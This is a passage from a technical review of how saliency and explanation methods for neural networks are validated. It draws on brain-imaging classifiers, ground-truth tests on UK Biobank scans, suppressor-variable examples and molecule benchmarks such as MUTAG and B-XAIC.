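| Region removed | Accuracy lost, PsyMRI (standard deviation) | Accuracy lost, REST-meta-MDD (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
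| Thalamus | 6.27 points (2.17) | 4.62 points (1.08) |
| Heschl's gyrus | 5.99 points (3.88) | 4.12 points (1.47) |

The classifiers in this study averaged only 61% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, so a loss of five points is about half of their advantage over chance. Because the researchers ablated every region, the loss for the thalamus can be compared with the losses elsewhere. Qin and colleagues' 14 removals do not allow this comparison.

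The two methods also complement each other, because GNNExplainer roughly tests sufficiency and ablation tests necessity. Only the thalamus passed both tests in both datasets. Removing Heschl's gyrus, which handles hearing, reduced accuracy nearly as much as removing the thalamus. Someone choosing regions by how well they fit theories of depression would probably have overlooked it.

After these tests, Gallo and colleagues turned to the literature and found earlier reports of an overactive thalamus in depression. The ablation already supports the claim that the saliency map reflects what the model uses, so the earlier reports are needed only as evidence about whether the thalamic signal is related to depression.

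The evidence for that second link is weaker. A network trained on PsyMRI classified only 54.2% of REST-meta-MDD correctly, and one trained on REST-meta-MDD classified 56.4% of PsyMRI correctly, so what the models learned barely transfers. Gallo and colleagues add that low accuracy makes any visualisation less reliable. Patients in REST-meta-MDD also had stronger thalamic connections in a simple group comparison corrected for age, sex, site and head motion, but the differences were very small, averaging 0.12 standard deviations. PsyMRI showed a similar pattern, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

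Differences in alertness, rather than a lasting abnormality of the thalamus, could also explain the strong thalamic connections. Gallo and colleagues cite evidence that the thalamus and cortex uncouple in light sleep, and that depressed people tend to be unusually vigilant. They interpret the connections as a possible sign of a wider dysfunction in depression. But if the healthy volunteers dozed off more often in the scanner, the classifier could have learned to detect who was awake. Earlier resting scans would contain the same difference, so citing more of them would not distinguish the two explanations. A record of how alert each person was during the scan might distinguish them.

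## Saliency methods tested on brain scans where the answer is known

Nobody knows which regions a correct map of an autism or depression classifier would highlight, so nobody can tell whether such a map is right. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, avoided this problem by training networks on structural brain scans of about 45,000 people from UK Biobank to predict quantities whose location in the brain was already known. If an explainer then highlights a distant part of the brain, the explainer is most likely wrong.

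The models were 3D convolutional networks, which process a scan as a block of small cubes called voxels. Because they were not GNNs, the scores below don't transfer to graph versions of the same explainers, but the test design and some of the reasons for failure do.

Three of the explainers matter most here. Grad-CAM is the method described earlier, applied to the last convolutional layer. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's output and passes it back layer by layer, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed it, until every voxel has a share. SmoothGrad adds random noise $\varepsilon_i$ to the scan several times (20 in this study) and averages the gradients:

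$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f(x+\varepsilon_i)}{\partial x}$$

Grad-CAM and LRP are the most common saliency methods in brain imaging. Siegel and colleagues tallied the methods in one review of brain-imaging studies and found Grad-CAM and its close relatives 23 times, LRP five times and SmoothGrad not at all.

### Building a target with a known location

Training a network to predict the volume of one structure, such as the hippocampus, would not establish which regions a saliency map should highlight, because brain measurements are correlated through head size, ageing and the scanner. The network could predict hippocampal volume from the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces that tend to enlarge as the brain shrinks. A map that highlighted the ventricles could then be faithful to the network or wrong, and the test would not show which.

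Siegel and colleagues therefore removed the shared part of each measurement. For a structure deep in the brain, they collected 99 measurements of such structures, and for a region of the cortex 444 cortical ones, always leaving out those of the target itself. They reduced the collection to its principal components $\text{PC}_k$, the main patterns in which the measurements vary together, and subtracted whatever these could predict:

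$$y_{\text{corrected}} = y_{\text{raw}} - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\beta_k\,\text{PC}_k$$

The coefficients $\beta_k$ come from an ordinary regression. The researchers chose $K$ by eye, from maps of where the corrected value still correlated with the scan, and their choices ranged from 15 to 425 components. The correction raised the share of voxels significantly correlated with hippocampal volume that lay in the target area from 11% to 90%. It worked less well for the thickness of the short insular gyrus, a small fold of cortex, where the share rose from 7% to 52%.

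To check the result, they set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on what was left. They measured success by $R^2$, the share of the variation between people that a network accounts for. With the whole scan, $R^2$ was 0.74 for the brightness of the pallidum, a structure deep in the brain, and 0.72 for the hippocampus. Without the target region, it fell to 0.00 and 0.04. It was at most 0.04 for nine of the ten targets and 0.31 for the other, the brain stem.

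Retraining is a weak test of what an existing model uses, but it suits this check because the question is where the information lies. The researchers also blanked out a margin around each region, but they report its width as 20 mm in one place and 2 mm in another. If it was 20 mm, the check shows only that the signal lies in the region or within 20 mm of it.

The second stage combined two corrected measurements into an "artificial disease", so a correct saliency map now had to highlight two separate places. A person had the first disease if the area of their gyrus rectus, a strip of cortex at the base of the frontal lobe, was above the 60th percentile and the volume of their caudate, a structure deep in the brain, was at or below the 40th. The second disease paired a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus. The networks diagnosed the two diseases with 83% and 80% accuracy, a modest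 gain over the 75% they would have scored by calling everyone healthy.

In the third stage, the networks predicted the total volume of white matter lesions, small bright patches that become more common with age and vascular disease. The right answer now differed from person to person, and the researchers took it from software that outlines each person's lesions.

### How the explainers scored

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of a map's total score that falls inside the correct region:

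$$\text{RMA} = \frac{\text{relevance inside the correct region}}{\text{total relevance}}$$

The true positive rate is the percentage of people for whom the target was among the three highest-scoring brain regions. With about 100 regions ranked, a random map would place the target in the top three about 3% of the time. The false positive rate is the percentage of people whose map had a score more than 2 cm from the target that exceeded the 99th percentile of the scores within 2 cm. This definition is lenient enough to remain valid whichever margin the researchers used in the masking check.

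SmoothGrad scored significantly higher than every version of Grad-CAM and LRP on relevance mass accuracy (p < 0.00001).

| Target | Grad-CAM, true positives | SmoothGrad, true positives | LRP, false positives (four rule sets) | SmoothGrad, false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 71% | 99% | 11–45% | 1% |
| Putamen, brightness | 0% | 99% | 26–48% | 1% |
| Caudate, volume | 84% | 100% | 29–59% | 0% |
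| Hippocampus, volume | 6% | 99% | 41–72% | 0% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 99% | 86–99% | 4% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 14% | 100% | 63–86% | 22% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 68% | 99% | 23–35% | 5% |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 61% | 99% | 8–22% | 2% |

Grad-CAM's performance seems erratic, although Siegel and colleagues write that it "consistently failed". It found the caudate in 84% of people but the nearby putamen in none, so a test on the caudate alone would have made it look reliable. Using an earlier layer did not reliably help. One layer group down, the rate for the hippocampus rose from 6% to 65%, but the rate for the caudate fell from 84% to 8%.

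LRP did worst on the two thickness targets, where the correction also left the most correlation outside the target area. Some of its false positives there may therefore reflect an imperfect target. This can't explain the 29–59% false positives for the caudate, where 99% of the significant voxels lay in the target area after correction.

The researchers attribute the poor results to differences between brain scans and photographs. Grad-CAM uses a coarse final layer and relies on the network building objects out of simpler parts, but a lesion is just a patch of unusually bright voxels. The popular rule sets for LRP favour sharp edges, so they highlight the borders of the ventricles and the brain stem. The simplest LRP rule, which amounts to multiplying each input by its gradient, did well, so the problem seems to be the rule sets rather than relevance propagation itself.

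To test this account, Siegel and colleagues ran the same explainers on 7,769 photographs in which an outline marked the main object. The ranking reversed, with LRP and Grad-CAM scoring well and SmoothGrad less well. The comparison isn't quite even, because the outline marks only the object and a classifier may also use the background. Still, the reversal is a good reason not to assume that an explainer validated on one kind of data works on another. *Signal or noise?*, a 2026 study of networks that analyze heart traces, also calls for task-specific checks.

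### What carries over to graphs

The reversal is also a reason not to adopt SmoothGrad for GNNs without testing it on them, since a brain graph differs from a scan at least as much as a scan differs from a photograph.

The reasons for Grad-CAM's failure carry over only in part to GNNs. Convolutional networks usually shrink the image as they process it, so the last layer is blurry. Many GNNs keep every node to the end and don't lose resolution this way. But message passing has mixed the nodes' values by the last layer, so Grad-CAM applied there could highlight the wrong nodes. Kim and Ye's maps are less exposed to this problem because they are computed at the input layer. LRP's tendency to highlight the edges of the ventricles has no direct counterpart in a graph whose nodes hold correlations instead of brightness.

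The design would transfer more easily. A research group could take the average connection strength of one region, subtract the part that can be predicted from the other regions, and train a GNN on the remainder. In graphs like those of Gallo and colleagues, the masking check would have to delete both the region's node and its entry in every other node's list of correlations. Otherwise the other nodes would still contain the information.

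### The fourth stage: agreement with the ageing literature

In the last stage, Siegel and colleagues judged saliency maps by their agreement with earlier findings, as papers on brain classifiers do. They trained networks to predict people's age, a task for which nobody knows the correct map, and compared each map with 17 regions that an earlier analysis of several samples had linked to ageing. For each person, they ranked 101 regions and counted how many of the top 17 were on that list. Unlike most such comparisons, this one had a fixed list and a score.

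SmoothGrad's maps overlapped strongly with the list. The paper's main figure shows Grad-CAM and LRP on a colour scale that runs from the lowest to the highest score in each row. This ranks the explainers but does not show whether the maps from the methods that failed would have looked plausible on their own.

LRP's overlap with the list could have arisen even if its maps contained no information about the model. A random ranking would share 17 × 17 / 101, or about 2.9, of its top 17 regions with the list, an overlap of 17%. But the list includes the brain stem and four entries for the ventricles, which LRP highlights whatever the target. A map that always put those five first and filled the other 12 places at random would match 5 + 12 × 12 / 96, or 6.5, regions on average. That is an overlap of 38%, more than twice the chance level, without any information about the model. Siegel and colleagues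 call this stage a plausibility check and not ground truth, and they ran it after the stages with known answers.

Their multiple sclerosis example shows what can happen without the earlier stages. Networks that estimate age from brain scans tend to overestimate the age of people with neurodegenerative disease, and researchers use explainers to find out which brain changes cause the overestimate. Siegel and colleagues compared maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy controls, using the same trained model for every explainer.

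LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation gave the area around the enlarged ventricles *more* weight in the patients. If these methods are right, the network treats damage from the disease as a sign of old age. SmoothGrad, DeepLift (which compares the scan with an average one) and input times gradient gave the same area *less* weight, as though the network had learned to discount the damage, perhaps from undiagnosed cases in the training data. The methods disagreed in the same way when the researchers retrained the model from a different random start.

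Both accounts are plausible. The first fits earlier work better, because enlarged ventricles are among the reported markers of ageing and such models are usually thought to confuse disease with age. A researcher who chose between the maps by their agreement with the literature would probably have picked the group that includes both methods that failed the known-target tests. Those tests don't prove that SmoothGrad is right about this model. A more direct test would be to edit the ventricles in the patients' scans and see whether the predicted age changes.

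### Randomising the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed an easier test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. It replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the last layer and working back towards the input, and computes a new map at each step. If the map hardly changes, it can't depend much on what the network learned. A companion test, label shuffling, retrains the network on randomly reassigned labels and compares the new maps with the originals.

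Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed both alone and combined with Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues compared such saliency maps to the output of an edge detector, which needs no model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) describes a network trained on handwritten digits with shuffled labels. The network could only guess, yet many explainers still produced sensible-looking maps of a zero.

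Grad-CAM passed the test in 2018 but missed the putamen every time in 2025. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition, so passing it doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. An explainer that used the weights to generate random noise would also pass.

A poor result on the randomisation test is also hard to interpret. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a bird's outline stays visible in maps of input times gradient however many layers are randomised. Multiplying by the input makes the picture show up in the map. Yet input times gradient was among the better methods in the known-target tests. Measuring the change is also difficult, since *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that numerical measures sometimes registered a difference between maps that looked very similar. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022)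 criticises using the test to evaluate explanations at all.

The comparison with edge detection has held up better. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a translucent watermark covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful clue. In the second it appeared on half of each, and in the third on none. The AUROC of the networks trained on the first version fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was uninformative, which shows that they had used it.

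Five explainers, including integrated gradients and two versions of LRP, highlighted the watermark in all three cases. The presence of a watermark in a test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in the importance assigned to that area, and whether the watermark had been a clue during training explained at most 3%.

This casts doubt on a well-known success. An earlier study used LRP on a classifier of horse pictures and found that it highlighted a photographer's watermark, which the classifier had apparently learned to exploit. That conclusion is plausible and may well be correct, but the map was weak evidence for it, because Clark and colleagues' results suggest that LRP would probably have highlighted the watermark even in a classifier that ignored it. In a brain graph, a region with large feature values or unusually many connections might have the same effect as a bright watermark,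 though Clark and colleagues did not test graphs.

### A correct explanation that looks wrong

All these errors make a bad map look good, but comparison with the literature can also count against a good map. The simplest example has two brain regions. Let the label $s$ be +1 for patients and −1 for controls. The signal in region A is $s + n$, where $n$ is noise, such as a trace of breathing, that is +1 or −1 with equal probability whatever the diagnosis. The signal in region B is $n$ alone.

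Region B alone gives 50% accuracy, which is no better than chance. Region A alone gives 75%, because its value is 0 in half of all people, and a value of 0 gives no information about the label. Subtracting B from A leaves exactly $s$, so the best classifier is $f = A - B$, with 100% accuracy. Statisticians call B a suppressor variable because it has no relationship with the label but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in A, which does.

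The last two columns give the integrated gradients for this classifier, with a baseline of 0.

| $s$ | $n$ | A | B | $f = A - B$ | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | 1 | +1 | 2 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 |

In half of the cases, region B receives all of the attribution. The plain gradients, 1 and −1, are equal in size. Setting B to 0 lowers accuracy from 100% to 75%, which also shows that B matters, so a faithful map has to highlight it. But a study that compared patients with controls would find no difference in B, and researchers would have no reason to mention it. The classifier is removing an artefact, but a reviewer might call the map noisy or suspect the classifier of relying on an artefact.

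A suppressor can even score higher on a saliency map than the feature that carries the signal. If B measured the noise at half strength, $n/2$, the best classifier would be $A - 2B$, and B's gradient would be twice as large as A's in magnitude.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) tested saliency methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal was in the upper and lower left corners, and a distracting pattern was in the upper left and upper right. The upper right therefore contained no information about the label, but a model could use it to remove the distracting pattern from the upper left. Most methods highlighted the upper right, including gradients, LRP and the widely used LIME and SHAP. Some, including LRP, gave it much more importance than the lower left, which contained the signal without the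 distracting pattern. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) later introduced similar benchmarks for non-linear problems.

Wilming and colleagues count these highlights as errors because they hold that a feature can be important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label. The highlights are correct by the definition of faithfulness used so far. The disagreement is about what a map is for. Highlighting B helps someone auditing the model, who needs to know that the model uses it, but would mislead someone looking for the biology of a disease. Similarly, if a model used a patient's sex to adjust the normal level of a blood marker, a doctor might wrongly conclude that sex affected the risk.

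One of the methods that ignored the suppressor, the linear activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the example, the output is $s$, so A scores $\text{Cov}(s+n,\,s) = 1$ and B scores $\text{Cov}(n,\,s) = 0$. These scores are the right ones to compare with studies of group differences, which measure the same sort of thing. However, they don't faithfully describe the model, because a third region that tracked $s$ would score highly even if the classifier never used it. A paper could report both kinds of map and say which one it compares with the literature.

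In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for many explainers on a problem of this kind. They also warned that a pathologist may look for familiar patterns in a saliency map and overlook the rest, which could strengthen false beliefs that the pathologist and the developers already share.

Brain graphs seem well suited to suppressors. Two regions that share noise will often be neighbours, and a GNN that weights a node's own value differently from its neighbours' values can learn to subtract one region's value from the other's.

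Suppressors also complicate the known-target tests. A corrected measurement is a raw one minus the brain-wide effects, so the ideal network would estimate those effects from the rest of the brain and subtract them, as in $A - B$. The masking check can't rule this out, because B is useless once A is gone. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that in medicine an explainer should prioritize regions directly related to the target. If the networks do use suppressors, some of LRP's false positives might be faithful. But gradients also respond to suppressors, and SmoothGrad rarely showed a strong highlight far from the target, so the networks probably did not rely heavily on any one distant structure. Training a network on the target region alone would show how much the rest of the brain contributes.

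## Molecule classifiers trained on a known chemical rule

Siegel and colleagues could only approximate the correct explanation for their brain scans, because some information about each target remained elsewhere in the brain. With molecules, researchers can know the correct explanation exactly by inventing the property the network has to predict. If a molecule counts as "binding" whenever it contains certain groups of atoms, the reference explanation is the atoms in those groups. Comparing a saliency map with this reference is a much stronger test than comparing it with the literature.

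### Sixteen invented binding rules

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues designed such a test for drug discovery, where researchers want to know which parts of a molecule make it bind to a protein. They described it in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry* (2018; a later version appeared in *PNAS* in 2019). They labelled real molecules from ZINC, a public database, by 16 artificial rules. Each rule combined up to four functional groups, which are small arrangements of atoms that recur in many molecules. One rule required only a phenyl group, a ring of six carbon atoms. Another required a phenyl group, a primary amine (a nitrogen atom with two hydrogens) and an ether (an oxygen atom between two carbons).

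Collections of molecules are unbalanced because chemists choose what to make and test. If most molecules with an amine also had an ether, a network could ignore the ether and still do well. McCloskey and colleagues therefore balanced the data. For a rule with groups A and B, they took 1,200 molecules with each combination of groups (both, only A, only B or neither). A rule with three groups has eight combinations, so they took 9,600 molecules. They kept about a tenth of the molecules for testing.

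They trained two GNNs on each rule, a graph convolution model and a message passing neural network, and computed integrated gradients for every atom. The baseline was a blank molecule with all features set to zero. An ordinary network might give a blank molecule any prediction, so they added blank molecules to the training data and labelled half of them as binding. The networks learned to give the blank molecule a probability of 0.5, so an atom's score measures how far it moves the prediction away from complete uncertainty.

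### Computing an attribution AUC

To compare the scores with the rule, McCloskey and colleagues introduced the attribution AUC, which is the AUROC described earlier computed within a single molecule. Let $R$ be the atoms of the required group, $\bar R$ all the other atoms, and $a_i$ the score of atom $i$. Ignoring ties,

$$\text{attribution AUC} = \frac{1}{|R|\,|\bar R|}\sum_{i\in R}\sum_{j\in \bar R}\mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j],$$

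where $\mathbf{1}[a_i > a_j]$ is 1 if atom $i$ scores higher than atom $j$, and 0 otherwise.

This example uses acetamide, a molecule with four non-hydrogen atoms, and a hypothetical rule that requires a carbonyl group (a carbon atom double-bonded to an oxygen). The scores are invented.

| Atom | In the reference? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | yes | 0.50 |
| Nitrogen | no | 0.30 |
| Carbonyl carbon | yes | 0.15 |
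| Methyl carbon | no | 0.05 |

There are four pairs to compare. The oxygen scores higher than both atoms outside the reference, and the carbonyl carbon scores higher than the methyl carbon but lower than the nitrogen. The attribution AUC is therefore 3/4, or 0.75.

Some rules require a group to be absent. Its atoms should lower the prediction, so McCloskey and colleagues reverse the signs of the atoms' scores before ranking them, then average the resulting AUC with the AUC for the required groups. If a molecule has several correct answers, such as two phenyl rings, they use whichever gives the highest AUC, which makes the test more lenient. Henderson, Clevert and Montanari used a similar benchmark in *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity* (2021), and random scores reached 0.61 instead of 0.50 on a rule that required one benzene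 ring. A choice among several rings would explain the higher result.

### Accurate predictions from the wrong atoms

Both networks predicted the labels of the held-out molecules almost perfectly for nearly every rule. The attribution AUCs varied much more.

| Rule | Graph convolution: prediction AUC | Graph convolution: attribution AUC | Message passing: prediction AUC | Message passing: attribution AUC |
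|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naphthalene (two fused rings) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Fluoride and alcohol and no alkene | 1.0 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine and ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The graph convolution model had a prediction AUC of 0.995 on both the phenyl rule and the amine–ether–phenyl rule, but its attribution AUC was 0.98 on the first and 0.70 on the second. A chemist could not have detected this difference from the prediction scores. Longer rules tended to have lower attribution AUCs, but length does not fully explain the variation, since a rule about fluoride, alcohol and alkene had a higher attribution AUC than one about fluoride and carbonyl.

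Henderson and colleagues found the same pattern with other networks and explainers. Class activation mapping, which Arslan and colleagues used for their brain maps, had an average attribution AUROC of 0.99 on a benzene rule and 0.62 on a rule requiring an amine, an ether and a benzene ring. Grad-CAM at the last layer scored 0.68 and 0.48 on the same two rules, compared with 0.61 and 0.50 for random scores.

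### Editing molecules to find the fault

A low attribution AUC may result from a flaw in either the explainer or the model. Rathee and colleagues considered this kind of ambiguity impossible to resolve, but McCloskey and colleagues resolved it by editing molecules. If a model has learned a rule, edits that leave the rule satisfied should not change its prediction much, whatever the explainer highlights.

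The model predicted a 0.97 probability of binding for one molecule that satisfied the amine–ether–phenyl rule, but the saliency map gave high scores to several ring atoms that the rule does not mention. McCloskey and colleagues altered those atoms and put an extra carbon between them and the amine. The new molecule still had all three groups, but its predicted probability was 0.20. In a molecule for another rule, they changed a carbon–oxygen double bond to a single bond, and the prediction fell from 0.97 to 0.018, although by their account the rule still held. They found at least one successful edit for every rule without a high attribution AUC.

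These edits show that the models had not learned the rules. The balancing covered only the groups named in each rule, so the models could still use other features that tend to accompany those groups in ZINC. The test molecules also came from ZINC, so the same features helped predict their labels.

The edits are weaker evidence that the saliency maps were accurate. McCloskey and colleagues chose the edits by looking at the maps, and the edits worked, which supports the maps. But they do not report how many edits they tried, whether edits to low-scoring atoms worked as often, or whether a similar search would have fooled the naphthalene model, whose attribution AUC was perfect. A chemist also has to check each edit, since a network may react to a chemically impossible molecule simply because it is strange.

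### The ADRB2 receptor

McCloskey and colleagues then tried the method on a dataset that researchers use for a real drug target, the receptor ADRB2. They replaced the real binding labels with labels based on one hypothesis about what makes a molecule bind, namely a benzene ring plus a two-carbon chain attached to a positively charged nitrogen. This gave 934 positives and 14,290 negatives.

The graph convolution model had a prediction AUC of 1.0 on held-out molecules and an attribution AUC of 0.11. The maps consistently highlighted only the charged nitrogen. The reference has nine atoms, and a map that ranked the nitrogen first and the other eight atoms last would score 1/9, or 0.11. Editing a molecule to break the rule lowered the model's prediction only from 0.999 to 0.995, which confirmed that the fault was in the model.

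The charged nitrogen is part of the hypothesis. A chemist who had trained a classifier on the real labels and seen the map highlight the nitrogen could have cited the ADRB2 literature and called the map validated. Comparing the map with the exact reference exposed the problem because the comparison also included the eight atoms that the map missed. Narrative comparisons rarely count missed atoms.

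The experiment shows that a network can score perfectly on these molecules without learning the hypothesis, even when the hypothesis is true by construction. It doesn't reveal how real drugs bind to ADRB2, but a network trained on the real labels could easily take the same shortcut. McCloskey and colleagues recommend running this check before interpreting a map of real data, and suggest simplifying the model or adding training data if the check fails.

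### Nitro and amine groups as the right answer

For real properties, researchers usually take the reference explanation from the chemical literature. The standard example is mutagenicity, the tendency to cause mutations, which laboratories test on *Salmonella* bacteria. Two datasets are often called MUTAG. The smaller has 188 molecules, and *RelEx* (2020) describes them all as nitro compounds, meaning they contain a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens (NO₂). The presence of a nitro group therefore can't separate the two classes in that dataset. The larger dataset, also known as Mutagenicity, has 4,337 molecules.

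Ying and colleagues wrote that GNNExplainer "correctly identifies" carbon rings, amine groups (NH₂) and nitro groups, on the grounds that these are known to be mutagenic. *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020), which introduced PGExplainer, reported that carbon rings occur in both mutagenic and non-mutagenic molecules, so it dropped the rings and kept the amine and nitro groups as the reference. *NICE* (2026) still calls these two groups the ground truth.

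Both groups also occur in both classes. The counts in the first two rows of the table come from *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2021), and the third row and the class totals come from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022).

| Group | Among 2,401 mutagenic molecules | Among 1,936 non-mutagenic molecules | Share of molecules with the group that are mutagenic |
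|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro | 596 (25%) | 97 (5%) | 86% |
| Amine | 501 (21%) | 251 (13%) | 67% |
| Nitro on a benzene ring | 448 (19%) | 83 (4%) | 84% |

A nitro group is strong evidence that a molecule is mutagenic, but more than half of the mutagenic molecules contain neither a nitro nor an amine group, and at most 1,097 contain either. A rule that called a molecule mutagenic whenever it had one of the two groups would be right for at most 64% of the dataset, even on the most favourable assumption about how often the groups occur together. The GNN in *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* was 88.5% accurate, so it must have used much more than these two groups.

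The amine is the weaker half of the reference, since 55% of all the molecules are mutagenic anyway. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* rejects it, arguing that amines become fully mutagenic only after enzymes activate them, and that the tests behind the dataset left out those enzymes. It takes this argument from the 1991 paper behind the 188-molecule dataset and applies it to the larger dataset, which has a different origin, so the argument may not hold there. But other evidence also casts doubt on the amine. *An investigation into pharmaceutically relevant mutagenicity data* reports that only 22% of Novartis's aryl-amines, in which the nitrogen is attached to an aromatic ring, tested positive.

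The position of other atoms matters too. *Generating Graphs for a Reason* (2026) lists 4-chloroaniline as mutagenic and 2-chloroaniline as not mutagenic. Both have an amine on a benzene ring, and they differ only in where the chlorine is attached to the ring. A reference that marks the amine would be identical for both molecules, so it can't explain why their labels differ.

### What the nitro reference leaves out

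The literature lists many causes of mutagenicity besides nitro and amine groups. According to *Feature combination networks for the interpretation of statistical machine learning models*, Kazius and colleagues derived 29 toxicophores, or structures linked to mutagenicity, from the 4,337 molecules. *Global Concept Explanations for Graphs by Contrastive Learning* (2024) found that a GNN responded to several of these structures, including epoxides and azides. The GNN also associated trifluoromethyl and sulfonic acid groups with the non-mutagenic class. A benchmark that marks only nitro and amine groups would penalise a saliency map for highlighting any of these other structures.

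Other dependencies look more like faults. *XGNN* (2020) built artificial molecules that pushed a GNN trained on MUTAG towards one class or the other. The mutagenic ones contained carbon rings and nitro groups, as chemists would expect, but combinations of chlorine, bromine and fluorine always led to a non-mutagenic prediction. Halogens are not a general sign of safety, and *Ising on the Graph* (2024) describes a curated version of the larger dataset that counts aliphatic halides (a halogen attached to a non-aromatic carbon) among the toxicophores. It adds that the reference often ignores the surroundings of the marked atoms. Someone who examined only the saliency maps of nitro compounds could approve the MUTAG-trained GNN without noticing how it treats chlorine.

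A highlighted nitro group also doesn't show how the model uses it. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) tested a GNN on 6,000 artificial graphs, 1,000 for each number of nitro groups from zero to five. The GNN classified 984 of the graphs with no nitro groups as non-mutagenic, and 71 of those with five. It seemed to classify molecules as non-mutagenic unless they had enough nitro groups, whereas under the chemical rule a single nitro group makes a molecule mutagenic.

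An explanation can also match the reference but fail a faithfulness test. *Generative Causal Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* kept the 15 edges that each explainer ranked highest and fed only these back into the GNN. PGExplainer's selections preserved the prediction for 22.5% of mutagenic molecules, compared with 60.0% for GNNExplainer and 64.0% for the paper's own method. In the examples shown, PGExplainer had found the nitro groups, but the GNN also needed something else, often a carbon ring. The paper was promoting a competing method, and fragments of molecules are unusual inputs, but the other explainers were also tested on fragments.

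One way to make the rule a usable reference is to remove the molecules that break it. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* kept only the mutagenic molecules that have a nitro group on a benzene ring and the non-mutagenic ones that don't. The rule then holds for every remaining molecule, and a GNN trained on them was 98% accurate. But this filtering also removes 1,953 of the 2,401 mutagenic molecules, so a good score on the filtered data is only weak evidence that a method can explain mutagenicity in general.

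Editing molecules has also provided some evidence of what GNNs rely on. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026) generated edited molecules meant to change a GNN's prediction, and 93.0% of them had an altered nitro–benzene group. This is good evidence that the GNN relied on that group, but only in molecules chosen because they contained it and the GNN had classified them as mutagenic. On the filtered dataset, *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) could reverse every mutagenic prediction by deleting one edge. However, the paper notes that arbitrary damage to a molecule can also reverse a prediction.

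When the rule is exact, a high score for an atom outside it points to a fault in the model or the explainer, and editing the molecule can often show which. When the reference is partial, the atom may instead be a real cause that the reference omits. Agreement with a partial reference supports what the map shows about the nitro group but does not test whatever else the model uses. Saliency maps of autism classifiers have the same limitation, and the literature behind them is less settled.

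### Exact rules for 50,000 drug-like molecules

*B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that many standard benchmarks for graph explanations have trivial solutions or several redundant explanations. Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, objected to MUTAG in particular because its experimental labels may depend on subtler factors than the nitro group. They replaced it with 50,000 molecules from ChEMBL, a database of drug-like compounds, and seven properties that follow exactly from structure:

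- whether the molecule contains boron;
- whether it contains phosphorus;
- whether it contains a halogen;
- whether it contains an indole, a particular pair of fused rings;
- whether it contains any of a list of patterns known to disturb laboratory tests (PAINS);
- whether it has more than four rings;
- whether it has a ring of more than six atoms.

Proszewska and colleagues also scored molecules in which no atom should stand out. If a molecule has no boron, no particular part of it is the reason for the answer "no boron", so a good map should be roughly even. They counted a map as correct here if none of its scores was an outlier by a standard statistical rule. Studies that always report the top 5% of brain regions have no equivalent of this test, because their procedure highlights some regions every time.

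The results below are averages over the seven tasks for a graph isomorphism network, the most accurate of the architectures they tried.

| Explainer | Maps without outliers when no atom matters | AUROC when a pattern is present |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 52% | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 41% | 0.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 39% | 0.72 |
| GNNExplainer | 69% | 0.54 |

No explainer did well on both tests. Integrated gradients singled out atoms in 61% of cases where no atom should have stood out, and GNNExplainer ranked the correct atoms barely better than chance. Guided Backpropagation, which failed Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation test, was the best at finding patterns that were present, so it would have seemed the best choice if only molecules with the pattern had been compared.

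The network was also imperfect, with a weighted F1 above 98% on five tasks but about 93% on PAINS and large rings. For large rings, 93% is barely better than the score of about 92% that a model would get by always predicting "no", since only about 6% of the molecules have one. The revised paper also reports macro-F1, which counts both classes equally, and the network's score on large rings was only 70%. Low explanation scores on this task may well be due to the network rather than the explanation methods.

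Even when the chemical rule is exact, someone must decide what the reference should highlight. In the first version of the dataset, 1.35% of molecules had an empty reference for the large-ring task. In the revised version 94% do, because Proszewska and colleagues now treat a molecule without a large ring as having nothing to highlight. The averages above come from the first version, so the correction could change them somewhat.

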